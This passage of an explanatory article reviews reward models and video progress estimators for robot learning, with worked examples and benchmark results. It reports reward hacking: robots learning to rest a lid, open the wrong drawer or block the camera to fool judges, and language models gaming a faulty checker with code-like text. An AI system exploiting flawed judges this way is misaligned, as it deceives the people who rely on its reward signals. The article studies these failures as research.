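| Similarity with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Similarity with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Crafter, the agent did much worse with the similarity reward than with no extra reward. In Minigrid, scores varied too much between runs to be sure that the reward lowered them. The reward made no difference in Montezuma, where the agent has to fetch a key but also collected rewards in many other places, including for falling off cliffs.

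The learned judge made both kinds of mistake, so these scores don't show which kind hurt the agents. Huang and colleagues therefore built two flawed versions of a perfect judge. One left out the rewards for a certain percentage of the correct intermediate goals. The other kept all the rewards but added a small false reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of map locations. The agents with false positives did worse. However, a map has far more locations than goals, so the second judge probably made many more mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that scattered false rewards do harm, but it doesn't show that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

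Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which they treat the judge's reward as an estimate of a state's value under the best possible policy. If value falls by a tenth with each step from the goal, a state five steps away is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and a state fifteen steps away is worth 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21. A judge that wrongly credits the agent with carrying out an instruction may value its state at 0.59 when the agent still has to go back and carry it out, so the true value is 0.21.

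The argument uses an upper limit from earlier work on how far such estimates can leave an agent from the best policy. The limit has two parts: underestimates along the best path increase the first, and overestimates along the agent's own path increase the second. If the estimates are cautious enough, the second part is never positive, but a single overestimate can break this guarantee. This explains why caution is safer, but it does not prove that false positives slow learning, because it compares upper limits rather than actual results, and underestimates still increase the first part.

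BiMI, short for binary mutual information, makes the reward more cautious in two ways. The judge's score p(l | τ) for instruction l and behaviour τ must exceed a high threshold q, which the researchers set using examples of correct behaviour. The reward also shrinks if the judge has recently reported this instruction as fulfilled very often. If p(l) is that frequency, the agent receives, once per instruction,

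r = max(1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

where the bracket is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the judge has been reporting "climb the ladder" as fulfilled 40% of the time, the next report pays only 0.6.

BiMI helped most in Minigrid, and in Montezuma when combined with the novelty reward. In Crafter it lowered the score, and every version with a similarity reward did worse there than an agent with no extra reward. One possible reason is that frequency alone can't separate instructions the judge often credits by mistake from those the agent often fulfils. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with very rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In other settings, some credit for a partly correct attempt can help an agent explore.

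### Why a look-alike can pay better

Suppose a robot has to screw a lid onto a jar. It can try to turn the lid until the threads catch, or it can rest the lid on top so that the jar looks closed. With invented numbers, say that screwing works 5% of the time and resting works 90% of the time. The judge accepts every lid that is screwed on and 30% of those that are only resting there, and pays 1 whenever it accepts. If everything else earns nothing, the average rewards are

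screwing: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

resting: 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27

Resting the lid yields more than five times as much reward as screwing it on, even though the judge rejects most resting lids. Screwing would be the better choice only if the judge accepted fewer than 0.05 / 0.90 ≈ 5.6% of resting lids, or if the robot succeeded at screwing more than 27% of the time. The robot may never reach that success rate, because training steers it away from the attempts that would improve its skill.

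False negatives alone can't reverse the order in this example. If the judge rejects half of the properly closed jars but never accepts a resting lid, screwing the lid on earns 0.025 and resting it earns 0, so the robot still learns to screw the lid on, but more slowly.

Real training involves more than two options, and the robot can get better at the task and at the look-alike together. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, derive a rule for this from a common form of training that penalizes large departures from the original policy. When that penalty is strong, the share p(c) of attempts with outcome c changes in proportion to

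change in log p(c) ∝ (average reward for c) − (average reward for the attempts it competes with)

In one experiment, a simulated robot trained to open the middle of several drawers, with a vision-language reward model called Robometer scoring its attempts. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened only a wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer's average scores for these outcomes were 0.64 and 0.61, compared with 0.32 over all attempts. Under the rule that outcomes with above-average scores become more common, both should have increased. After training, success had risen by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the robot trained on the simulator's own check instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

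An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have thought Robometer was working. It also passed a standard check, because it separated successes from failures well overall. Most of the failures were easy to reject because the robot had achieved little.

Learning also depends on which attempts compete with each other. In a second task, the robot had to stack one cube and leave a similar one alone. It chose between them mostly by position, so stacking the wrong cube more often meant stacking the right one less often. In one arrangement, Robometer's average score was 0.67 for stacking the wrong cube and 0.55 for stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the robot would get worse, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%.

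### When false positives do less harm

The lid example assumes that the judge accepts a resting lid more readily than other failures. Suppose instead that it accepts 30% of every kind of failure. Screwing the lid on then has an expected reward of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335, because some failed attempts are also rewarded. Resting the lid has an expected reward of 0.30, so screwing it on is slightly better.

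*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general result for errors that depend only on whether an attempt is correct. Write ρ⁺ for the share of failures the judge accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of successes it rejects. If training compares each attempt with others at the same task, the errors multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In the lid example, J is 0.7, so the advantage of screwing shrinks from 0.05 to 0.035. The two kinds of error count equally here, and learning still goes in the right direction as long as J is positive.

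Some experiments with language models that write code support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives reached a best score of 0.878, compared with 0.896 when the two rates were swapped. The paper concludes that such differences don't establish a general preference for one kind of error over the other.

The results change when an agent can learn what triggers the error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models to solve arithmetic problems with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models soon got a reward for almost everything and stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing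 the word "python", they learned to write text that looked like code and ended with an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

These models were doing arithmetic, but the distinction between random and consistent mistakes also applies to robots. A robot can't exploit a judge's random mistakes, but if the judge consistently accepts actions that only look successful, the robot can learn to rest a lid on a jar without closing it, or to hold its arm where the camera image looks right.

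Correcting the judge during training can also prevent the problem. If new examples reduce its acceptance of resting lids from 30% to 3%, resting earns 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.027, less than the 0.05 for screwing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that allows this kind of correction. People watch two short clips of an agent and choose the better one, and a program learns a reward from their choices. As the agent improves, people compare new clips, particularly those where the program's prediction of their choice is least certain. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

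But people can correct only the mistakes they notice. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human judges into thinking it was holding the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Collecting more human judgments from the original view would probably have helped much less, because a real grasp and a fake one looked nearly the same from there.

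## How do models estimate a robot's progress from video?

A progress estimator takes a video and an instruction and returns a number for each moment, usually from 0 for the starting scene to 1 for the finished task. Engineers want this running score because a score based only on the end of an attempt doesn't show which movements helped. If a robot has to fetch a jar, clamp it and unscrew the lid, an attempt that fails at the lid gets the same final score of zero as one in which the arm never moved.

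A training program can turn these numbers into rewards by paying for changes. If pₜ is the estimate at moment t, then, leaving out discounting, the extra reward is

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

so a move from 0.40 to 0.55 pays 0.15, and falling back costs the same amount. This works only if the estimate drops when the robot loses ground.

An estimator also needs correct answers for training or testing. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, follow a common convention and define progress at frame t of an expert demonstration with T frames as t/T. At 15 seconds into a 30-second demonstration, the task counts as 50% done. These labels can be computed from the video's timing alone, but they assume that a skilled robot advances at a constant rate.

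*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, divides progress estimators into those that use a general vision-language model unchanged, such as GVL and TOPReward, and those that use a model trained further to judge progress, such as ProgressLM and Robometer.

### Shuffling the frames

Ma and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that a model shown a video in order tends to write steadily rising percentages, whatever the robot does. Their method, Generative Value Learning or GVL, hides the order:

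1. A program picks 30 frames from the video.
2. It shows the first frame as the starting point and shuffles the frames to be scored.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the instruction and writes a completion percentage for each frame in turn, with its earlier answers in view.
4. The program puts the frames back in order, along with their percentages.

The model needs the starting frame because many videos also make sense backwards. Without that frame, pictures of a drawer opening could equally show it closing. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also includes a warning that the robot may be unskilled and an instruction to give a negative percentage if the scene is worse than at the start.

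To test GVL on many datasets without training a robot on each, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation, or VOC. It compares the order of the frames by estimated progress with their order in time:

VOC = rank correlation(order by estimate, order in time)

It runs from −1 to 1. If no two estimates are equal, one can compute it as

VOC = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of frames and d is the difference between a frame's rank by estimate and its place in the video. Here are three invented judges scoring five frames of a successful demonstration, in percent.

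| Frame | What it shows | Careful judge | Judge with one slip | Frame counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm at rest | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | Gripper holding the lid | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | Lid resting on the jar | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | Lid half turned | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 5 | Lid tight | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VOC | | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The judge with one slip swaps frames 2 and 3, so Σd² = 2 and VOC = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The frame counter divides the frame number by five without using the image, and it gets a perfect score. It would get the same score on any successful demonstration of any task, even with the wrong instruction.

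GVL can't use this shortcut because its frames are shuffled. A high VOC is therefore stronger evidence of task understanding for GVL than for an estimator that sees the video in order. It still isn't proof, because the model could also infer the order from an arm moving steadily across a table.

On a sample from RT-1, a set of robot demonstrations, GVL averaged 0.74. The average was −0.08 when Ma and colleagues asked about one frame at a time. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, GVL's median was only 0.12. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised the median to 0.37, and even a video of a person doing the task helped.

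Ma and colleagues also used VOC to grade datasets. DROID, a large collection of household demonstrations, averaged −0.01, and they found that many of its low-scoring recordings had bad camera angles or a hidden arm. This is useful to know when training on DROID, but a low score can come from the estimator, the camera or the robot, and someone has to watch the video to tell which.

Ma and colleagues trained a robot to imitate demonstrations, giving more weight to the moments at which GVL's estimate rose. On seven real tasks with ten trials each, the robot did better than with ordinary imitation on four, the same on one and worse on two. The two worse tasks, opening a drawer and removing gears, also had the lowest VOC, apparently because the overhead camera didn't show enough detail.

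### Reading the probability of "True"

GVL depends on the model writing sensible percentages. With the open model Qwen3-VL 8B, GVL's VOC was only 0.218 on 33 robot datasets. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspected that such models capture more of what happens in the video than their written percentages show. Their method, released in February, does not require the model to write a number.

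TOPReward cuts the video into clips that all begin at the start and end later and later. After each clip, the prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The program then reads the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next token:

r(t) = log P("True" | video up to t, instruction)

To draw a curve from 0 to 1, it rescales these values within each video:

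s(t) = (r(t) − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r)

Suppose the probability of "True" is 0.02 after the first clip, 0.10 after the second and 0.50 after the third. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 give the same scores, even though the model assigns almost no chance that the task is finished after any of the clips. The curve shows when the evidence for completion grew, but it doesn't measure how much of the work is done. The program also can't draw the curve until the video has ended. Chen, Harrison and colleagues use the unscaled values to compare different attempts.

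They also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction given the video, but this worked less well. They suspect that an apple in view makes the word "apple" in "peel the apple" more probable, whether or not anyone has peeled it. The word "True" has no such association with apples. Association with the topic also made base language models rate a brake as a more probable writer of a parking ticket than an explorer.

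The table shows results on the 33 datasets, with 20 recordings from each. The average error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Model | VOC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| GVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.218 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.874 | 0.163 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.890 | 0.191 |
| TOPReward | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.430 | 0.321 |
| Robometer | Trained 4B model | 0.838 | 0.180 |

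TOPReward does worse than GVL on Gemini, possibly because Google's interface forces every prompt into a chat format. On three other sets of recordings, using a chat format lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's VOC from 0.945 to 0.500, even though the task and the video stayed the same. An engineer would have to check the effect of the chat format for each model.

Longer clips end later in the video, so TOPReward could in principle score well by tracking clip length. Chen, Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that VOC can't rule this out and tested it separately by pairing 150 videos of successful attempts with instructions for other tasks. This change wouldn't affect a score based only on length, but the average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a typical probability of about 19% to less than 1%.

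### Finding one picture in a demonstration

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) relies much less on elapsed time. The model, released in January, takes a single image of the robot at work and a demonstration of the whole task. The demonstration is a series of key pictures or a list of written steps, each marked with a percentage. The model first finds the step closest to the image, then determines whether the image comes before, at or after that step, and gives a percentage. If the image doesn't belong to the demonstration, the model should answer that no estimate is possible.

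The correct answers come from interpolation. If an image lies a fraction δ of the way from a step marked pⱼ to the next, its label is

p = pⱼ + δ × (pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ)

An image a quarter of the way from a 40% step to a 60% step is therefore labelled 45%. Elapsed time still affects the label, but only within a step, where it determines δ.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 25,000 examples with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 more, with rewards for finding the right step and for giving an accurate percentage. They tested the resulting model, ProgressLM, on their own benchmark, Progress-Bench, which has 3,325 images from 240 robot recordings of other tasks. With picture demonstrations, ProgressLM's error score was 13.8, compared with 18.9 for GPT-5 and 32.2 for the original 3B model. With written steps, its error score was 21.2, compared with 23.6 for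 GPT-5.

Written steps are harder because the model has to infer the state of the scene from them. In one task, the robot handles a pot lid in both step 1 and step 4, and the difference is whether the pumpkin has already been taken out of the pot. Many of the untrained models' answers clustered at 0%, 50% or 100% instead of spreading across the scale.

ProgressLM also declined to answer 8.5% of the answerable questions with picture demonstrations, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5. Sometimes no single image is enough to judge progress. If a robot has to put several identical cups in a box, picking up the first looks much like picking up the second. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, whose survey shares its lead author with ProgressLM, call progress a state that depends on history and can't be determined from one frame.

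### Comparing whole attempts

In March, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) released *Robometer*, the reward model that also rewarded a robot for opening the wrong drawer. They built it from Qwen3-VL 4B and trained it on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The collection includes many failed attempts, which are hard to label under the t/T convention because nobody knows what percentage to give each frame of a failure, though people can easily tell that a successful attempt was better.

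Robometer therefore learns from two kinds of label. On successful demonstrations, it predicts t/T for each frame. It also sees pairs of videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Some pairs match a success with a failure. Others include a video of a different task, with progress labels that are all zero, or a successful demonstration with part of it played backwards, so that its labels go down. All training clips have eight frames, so the model cannot use clip length as a clue. Once trained, the model can score a single video frame by frame.

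To test it, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues recorded 976 new videos at three institutions. One of their two measures was the correlation between estimates and time within successful videos. They call this VOC too, but they use Pearson's correlation, which depends on how closely the estimates follow a straight line as well as on their order. Estimates of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 100 for five frames have a rank correlation of 1 with time but a Pearson correlation of only 0.8. A judge that correctly reports slow work followed by a sudden success therefore scores lower.

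The other measure was Kendall's rank correlation between attempts. It takes the final scores of good, poor and failed attempts at the same task and checks every pair:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If the final progress estimates are 0.9 for a good attempt, 0.7 for a poor one and 0.8 for a failed one, two pairs are ranked correctly and one is ranked incorrectly, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. The frame counter gives every attempt a final estimate of 1, so all its pairs are ties and it scores zero.

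The difference between these measures is plain when the researchers add one kind of training at a time.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Adding the comparisons and the failures doubles Kendall's τ but hardly changes the correlation with time. Anyone who had measured only the correlation with time would have concluded that the additions were useless. RoboReward, the strongest rival on this measure, reached 0.50.

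Chen, Harrison and colleagues also report a Kendall correlation, 0.858 for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B on their own recordings. It can't be compared with Robometer's τ because it compares frames within one successful video, which makes it closer to VOC.

Papers also report different results for the same method. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured a correlation with time of about 0.4 for TOPReward, while its developers measured around 0.9 with the same 8B model. The type of correlation doesn't explain the gap, because TOPReward's Pearson correlation was also high in the developers' tests. Different recordings may be part of the reason, and the prompt format may be too, since a chat format can lower scores substantially.

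Mean absolute error, the last column in the TOPReward table, is the average distance between the estimate and a reference value:

error = (1/n) × Σ |estimate − reference|

This is the only one of these measures that checks whether a task is actually 60% complete when the model says it is, but it is only as accurate as the reference it compares estimates against. If the reference is t/T, the frame counter in the five-frame example has an error of zero and the careful judge is off by 15 percentage points. Chen, Harrison and colleagues had people mark where each part of the task begins and ends in their own benchmark of 130 tasks, so a judge that only tracks elapsed time should score worse there. On the 113 tasks used to test progress estimates, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B was off by 0.126 on average and Robometer by 0.160.

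### When progress goes down

Even successful attempts don't advance steadily. A robot may spend ten seconds lining up a plug and one second inserting it, or drop a bottle and pick it up again. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReSTEP, a benchmark for such cases released in October. It has 3,156 recordings, totaling almost 16 hours, of one type of robot turning parcels over and scanning medicine bottles. All end in success, but 263 include a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something was going wrong.

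The reference value rises in a straight line through each stage and falls during an error. If α is the rate of increase before the error, v the progress when it begins and L its length in frames, the value falls in each frame by

β = min(α, v / L)

and afterwards rises faster, so that it still reaches the end of the stage on time. Say the scanning stage covers progress from 0.25 to 0.50 and lasts 100 frames, which is 0.0025 per frame. The bottle slips after 40 frames, at 0.35, and the error lasts 20 frames. Progress falls to 0.30 and then has to rise by 0.005 per frame. This is better than a clock, but the size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasted instead of how much work it undid. A bottle that drops in an instant barely lowers the score, even if the robot has to start again.

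VOC gives a lower score to accurate estimates of such a recording. Suppose the robot drops the bottle before the fourth of five frames, so the correct values are 10, 40, 60, 20 and 100. The ranks of these values differ from the frame numbers by 0, 1, 1, −2 and 0, so a perfect estimator has a VOC of 1 − 36/120 = 0.7, while the frame counter still gets 1. Wang, Niu and colleagues therefore compute the rank correlation against their own reference values instead of time, which gives the perfect estimator 1 and the frame counter 0.7.

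They also built REMORA, an estimator that works while the robot is moving. It keeps a small memory of what each camera has recorded and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. A single picture may fit two stages, say 25% and 75%, so REMORA picks the probability peak closest to its previous estimate. Averaging the two would give 50%, which fits neither stage.

On the bottle task, replacing the peak with the median of the probabilities raised the average error from 0.033 to 0.060. On the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contains a mistake, the median did slightly better. Also on the parcel task, a version that saw only the last few frames had an error of 0.015, while one that looked back three seconds had an error of 0.011, about the same as REMORA.

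The comparison with SARM, an earlier estimator also trained on marked stages, is less clear. REMORA's error was lower on parcels (0.011 against 0.018) but only slightly lower on bottles (0.033 against 0.035), where SARM had the better rank correlation (0.978 against 0.959). Mistakes take up only about 3% of the bottle frames, so an average over all frames barely measures how well either model handles them. Both models also need stages and mistakes marked for each new task, unlike general estimators such as Robometer.

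### Methods since then

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), also from October, compares progress before and after a setback instead of assigning it an exact value. If a cup slips and falls back onto the table, the robot's exact progress is hard to judge, but it is clearly lower than before the drop or after the robot picks the cup up again. The model learns t/T from smooth demonstrations and these comparisons from recordings with stalls, drops and recoveries. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, policies rewarded this way succeeded at 60.0% of precise insertions, compared with 37.8% for policies rewarded by Robometer. On easier tasks, the figures were 90.0% and 81.7%.

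Other methods have gone back to using models without extra training. In *ARS* (2026), one agent proposes a timeline of what happened in the video, and another checks and corrects it before scoring each frame. *D&A* (2026) likewise has the model describe the scene before it assesses progress.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reports the broadest test so far. It covers 27 evaluators and 1,117 videos of real robots, including some where the arm moves without any effect and others where the robot makes progress and then loses it. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to filter recordings. But the moment-by-moment scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task, and no evaluator flagged when the camera view needed to judge the task was missing. These models are therefore safer to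 use for choosing between finished attempts than for rewarding a robot's individual movements, which is what the running score was meant for.

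## Why do models see progress in failed attempts, and what does it do to learning?

In *D&A*, Marius Memmel and colleagues describe a small test from April 2026. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. The program therefore rewarded the robot for moving, even though the robot was doing the opposite of the stated task.

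Memmel and colleagues call the tendency to see progress in failed attempts confirmation bias. In their account, the model treats the instruction as a correct description of the video and interprets the video to match. They attribute the bias to later training on human feedback, which makes models less likely to challenge what a user says.

The shirt example doesn't fit this diagnosis very well. GPT-5.3's program never refers to a shirt or an instruction, so it would return the same rewards for "fold the shirt" or "make some tea". The model may have relied on the instruction, or it may just have avoided judging the video.

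There are at least two other possible explanations. A model with poor perception may be unable to tell whether a gripper is holding a handle, and rely instead on what usually happens next. Or a model may have been trained on so many successful demonstrations that it predicts success. If the instruction causes the error, hiding it should help. If poor perception causes it, the model should mistake successes for failures as well as failures for successes, with or without an instruction. If the training data causes it, adding failures to the data should reduce the error.

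### A drawer that stayed shut

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained on robot data to judge progress, among other things. The model scored attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). It gave a 5 to a robot that missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer shut, but a 2 when the robot opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but still seemed to be holding the toy in the air.

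Lee and colleagues then showed the model the same videos and asked only for a detailed description. For the drawer that stayed shut, the model wrote that the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled back. For the drawer that opened, its description ended with the gripper ready to grasp. The instruction can't have caused these errors, because the prompt didn't include one. A gripper in front of a handle usually closes on it and pulls, so the invented ending is plausible text. These are only three videos, chosen to illustrate mistakes, so they don't show how common each kind is.

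*SOLE-R1* (March 2026) provides a larger count. Philip Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and identified the main cause of each failure. With GPT-5 as the judge, 42% of the failures came from seeing a success that hadn't happened, such as mistaking a gripper near an object for one holding it. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER were 38% and 35%. Missed contacts and other brief events accounted for 14 to 19% of failures.

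That looks like a bias towards success, which poor perception alone wouldn't explain, but it could also come from how the attempts were collected. The robots were training on these judges' rewards, and that training reinforces behavior the judges wrongly score highly. Undeserved high scores would therefore be overrepresented even if the judges had initially given undeserved high and low scores equally often.

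The instruction itself has some effect on the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps a robot video fixed and rewords its goal without changing the meaning, and the same video can receive opposite scores. Confirmation bias doesn't quite explain this, because a judge biased toward confirming the instruction would give both wordings a high score.

### Making failures out of successes

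The training data is a better-supported explanation. Most public robot recordings are demonstrations collected to teach robots by imitation, so nearly all of them end in success. To train a judge on such recordings, Lee and colleagues had to create the failed examples.

The researchers either kept a video and changed its instruction, or kept the instruction and cut a successful video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial completion of "place pepper in the shelf" and no progress on "clean the pot on the stove". Language models wrote the new instructions and checked that the scores made sense. The researchers also added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies on real tasks and score the results, including failures. They trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the combined set of about 45,000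 examples.

They tested these and 20 other models on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 examples that people had checked, and measured each model's average error on the five-point scale. RoboReward 8B did best, with an error of 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691 and GPT-5 with 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh with 0.906. GPT-5 mini may rank high partly because it helped make the test. It helped plan the false instructions and validate the scores, and the people checking the examples saw its reasons. But it also beat GPT-5 on the RoboArena recordings, where people had set the scores.

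To find out how much the manufactured failures mattered, the researchers trained the 4B model without them.

| Training of the 4B model | Error on all examples | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| All the data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training without the manufactured failures made the model considerably worse than it was before training. It still did well on RoboArena, the only source whose training data included real failures. It probably got worse elsewhere because every demonstration from the other sources had a score of 5, so the model learned to give high scores to anything that looked like those demonstrations.

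In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same bias toward success in a system that doesn't judge tasks. A world model predicts the video that a series of robot movements will produce. The researchers trained one on expert demonstrations, then replayed 50 recorded interactions in it, 20 of which had failed. It showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After they added recordings of the robot's own attempts, good and bad, to the training data, it did so for only one. The world model works from images and movements, so it had no instruction to confirm.

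### What the errors cost a robot

Lee and colleagues used these judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations, and the judge scored each attempt once, at the end. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
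| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER's average error on the benchmark was only about a quarter of a point larger than RoboReward's, yet the robot trained with it learned almost nothing about the monkey task. Average error doesn't show which attempts a judge gets wrong. If the judge gives full marks for holding the monkey over the towel, the robot earns no more reward for letting go. With 20 trials, however, the gap between RoboReward and the human labels on this task was only five successes, which could be chance.

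In the researchers' simulations, a judge's accuracy correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the robots it trained. Robots also learned much faster from a judge trained to give partial credit than from one trained to answer only whether the task succeeded. Trying to prevent undeserved credit by rewarding only success can therefore slow learning.

Schroeder and colleagues set a harder test in *SOLE-R1*. Their robots began with random movements and learned only from a model's rewards, without demonstrations or a signal of true success. SOLE-R1, the judge they built from Qwen3-VL 8B, writes a short explanation of what has changed since the last moment and then a progress score from −100 to 100. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, the robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini.

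Training with RoboReward and Robometer achieved almost nothing outside one of the simulators, which seems to conflict with RoboReward's results on the real arm. The difference may come from what the robots could do before training. The real arm could already roughly reach for things, so training only had to steer it. A robot that starts by moving at random gets into positions that no demonstration shows, and has far more chances to find one that the reward model overrates. RoboReward also scores only whole attempts, so an untrained robot gets little information about which movements helped.

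For each failed task, Schroeder and colleagues compared the judge's highest progress score with the highest true reward the robot earned. With GPT-5 and Gemini, the progress score was often high and the true reward close to zero. With SOLE-R1, both were usually low. Its scores tended to reflect the robot's failure, so an engineer could see the problem, but they were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn what to do instead.

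The failures in SOLE-R1's training data seem to be part of the reason. In simulation, the researchers inserted random movements into expert demonstrations, so that the arm missed or dropped things, and sometimes let it recover. When they left these recordings out, robots more often learned to look successful, for instance by hovering near the object. The training data still included demonstrations with stretches played backwards, which show progress falling, but apparently these weren't enough without examples of failed attempts.

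### Asking for more certainty

An engineer who can't retrain the judge can still make it stricter. Guo and colleagues had a robot policy practise inside their world model, then trained it on the imagined attempts that a vision-language model judged successful. In a sample labelled by people, the judge accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures when it answered yes or no directly. About a third of the accepted attempts (8 of 23) were therefore failures, which the policy would have learned to copy.

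They replaced the direct answer with a threshold. An attempt now counts as a success only if

P("yes" | video, instruction) > 0.8

They report that this substantially reduced the number of accepted failures. A stricter threshold also tends to reject more real successes, but that does little harm here because the world model can easily produce another imagined attempt and the policy never trains on the rejected ones. Rejecting successes would matter more for a robot learning by trial and error in a kitchen, which can make fewer attempts.

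After two rounds, average success on five real tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that learned only from its real successes. It is unknown how much of this gain came from the threshold, because the researchers didn't train a policy on the judge's direct answers. The threshold also can't help with a failure that the judge is confident about.

### Describing before judging

Memmel and colleagues instead changed the order of the judge's work. Their method, Describe and Assess, needs no training on robot data and uses an ordinary vision-language model in three steps:

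1. One call sees the instruction and the video, and lists the objects in the scene, including those that don't matter for the task.
2. A separate call sees the video and the list, but not the instruction, and describes each frame. Its prompt warns that the robot is imperfect and may do things that make no sense.
3. Another call sees the instruction and the descriptions. It first states what the scene would look like if the task were completely finished, then gives each frame a percentage.

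If o is the video and l the instruction, the reward is

R(o, l) = A(l, D(o))

where D is the description and A the assessment. The formula is a slight idealization, because the list of objects depends partly on the instruction.

The third prompt also includes a rule against renaming an object to suit the task. This rule mattered in the main robot experiment, where the instruction was to put the fruit in the bowl. The robot's starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. Describe and Assess gave no reward for the cone and a high reward for the banana, and success rose to 100% in about 90 minutes. TOPReward, which bases its reward on the probability that the model labels the task complete, gave high rewards for both objects, and success ended at 5%.

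The difference is impressive, but it reflects more than the method. Describe and Assess used Gemini 3 Flash, while TOPReward used a much smaller Qwen model, on which it works best. The task also suits a judge that works through text, since "banana" and "ice cream cone" are easy to tell apart in a sentence.

Memmel and colleagues also built a benchmark, D&A-Bench, with 27 successful and 27 failed attempts at tasks such as building a tower of five blocks. The table shows how well each method's final scores ranked these attempts (Kendall's τ, higher is better) and its error on RoboRewardBench (lower is better).

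| Method | D&A-Bench | RoboRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Describe and Assess, GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Describe and Assess, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Robometer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| One direct question, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| GVL | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| TOPReward | 0.24 | 1.80 |

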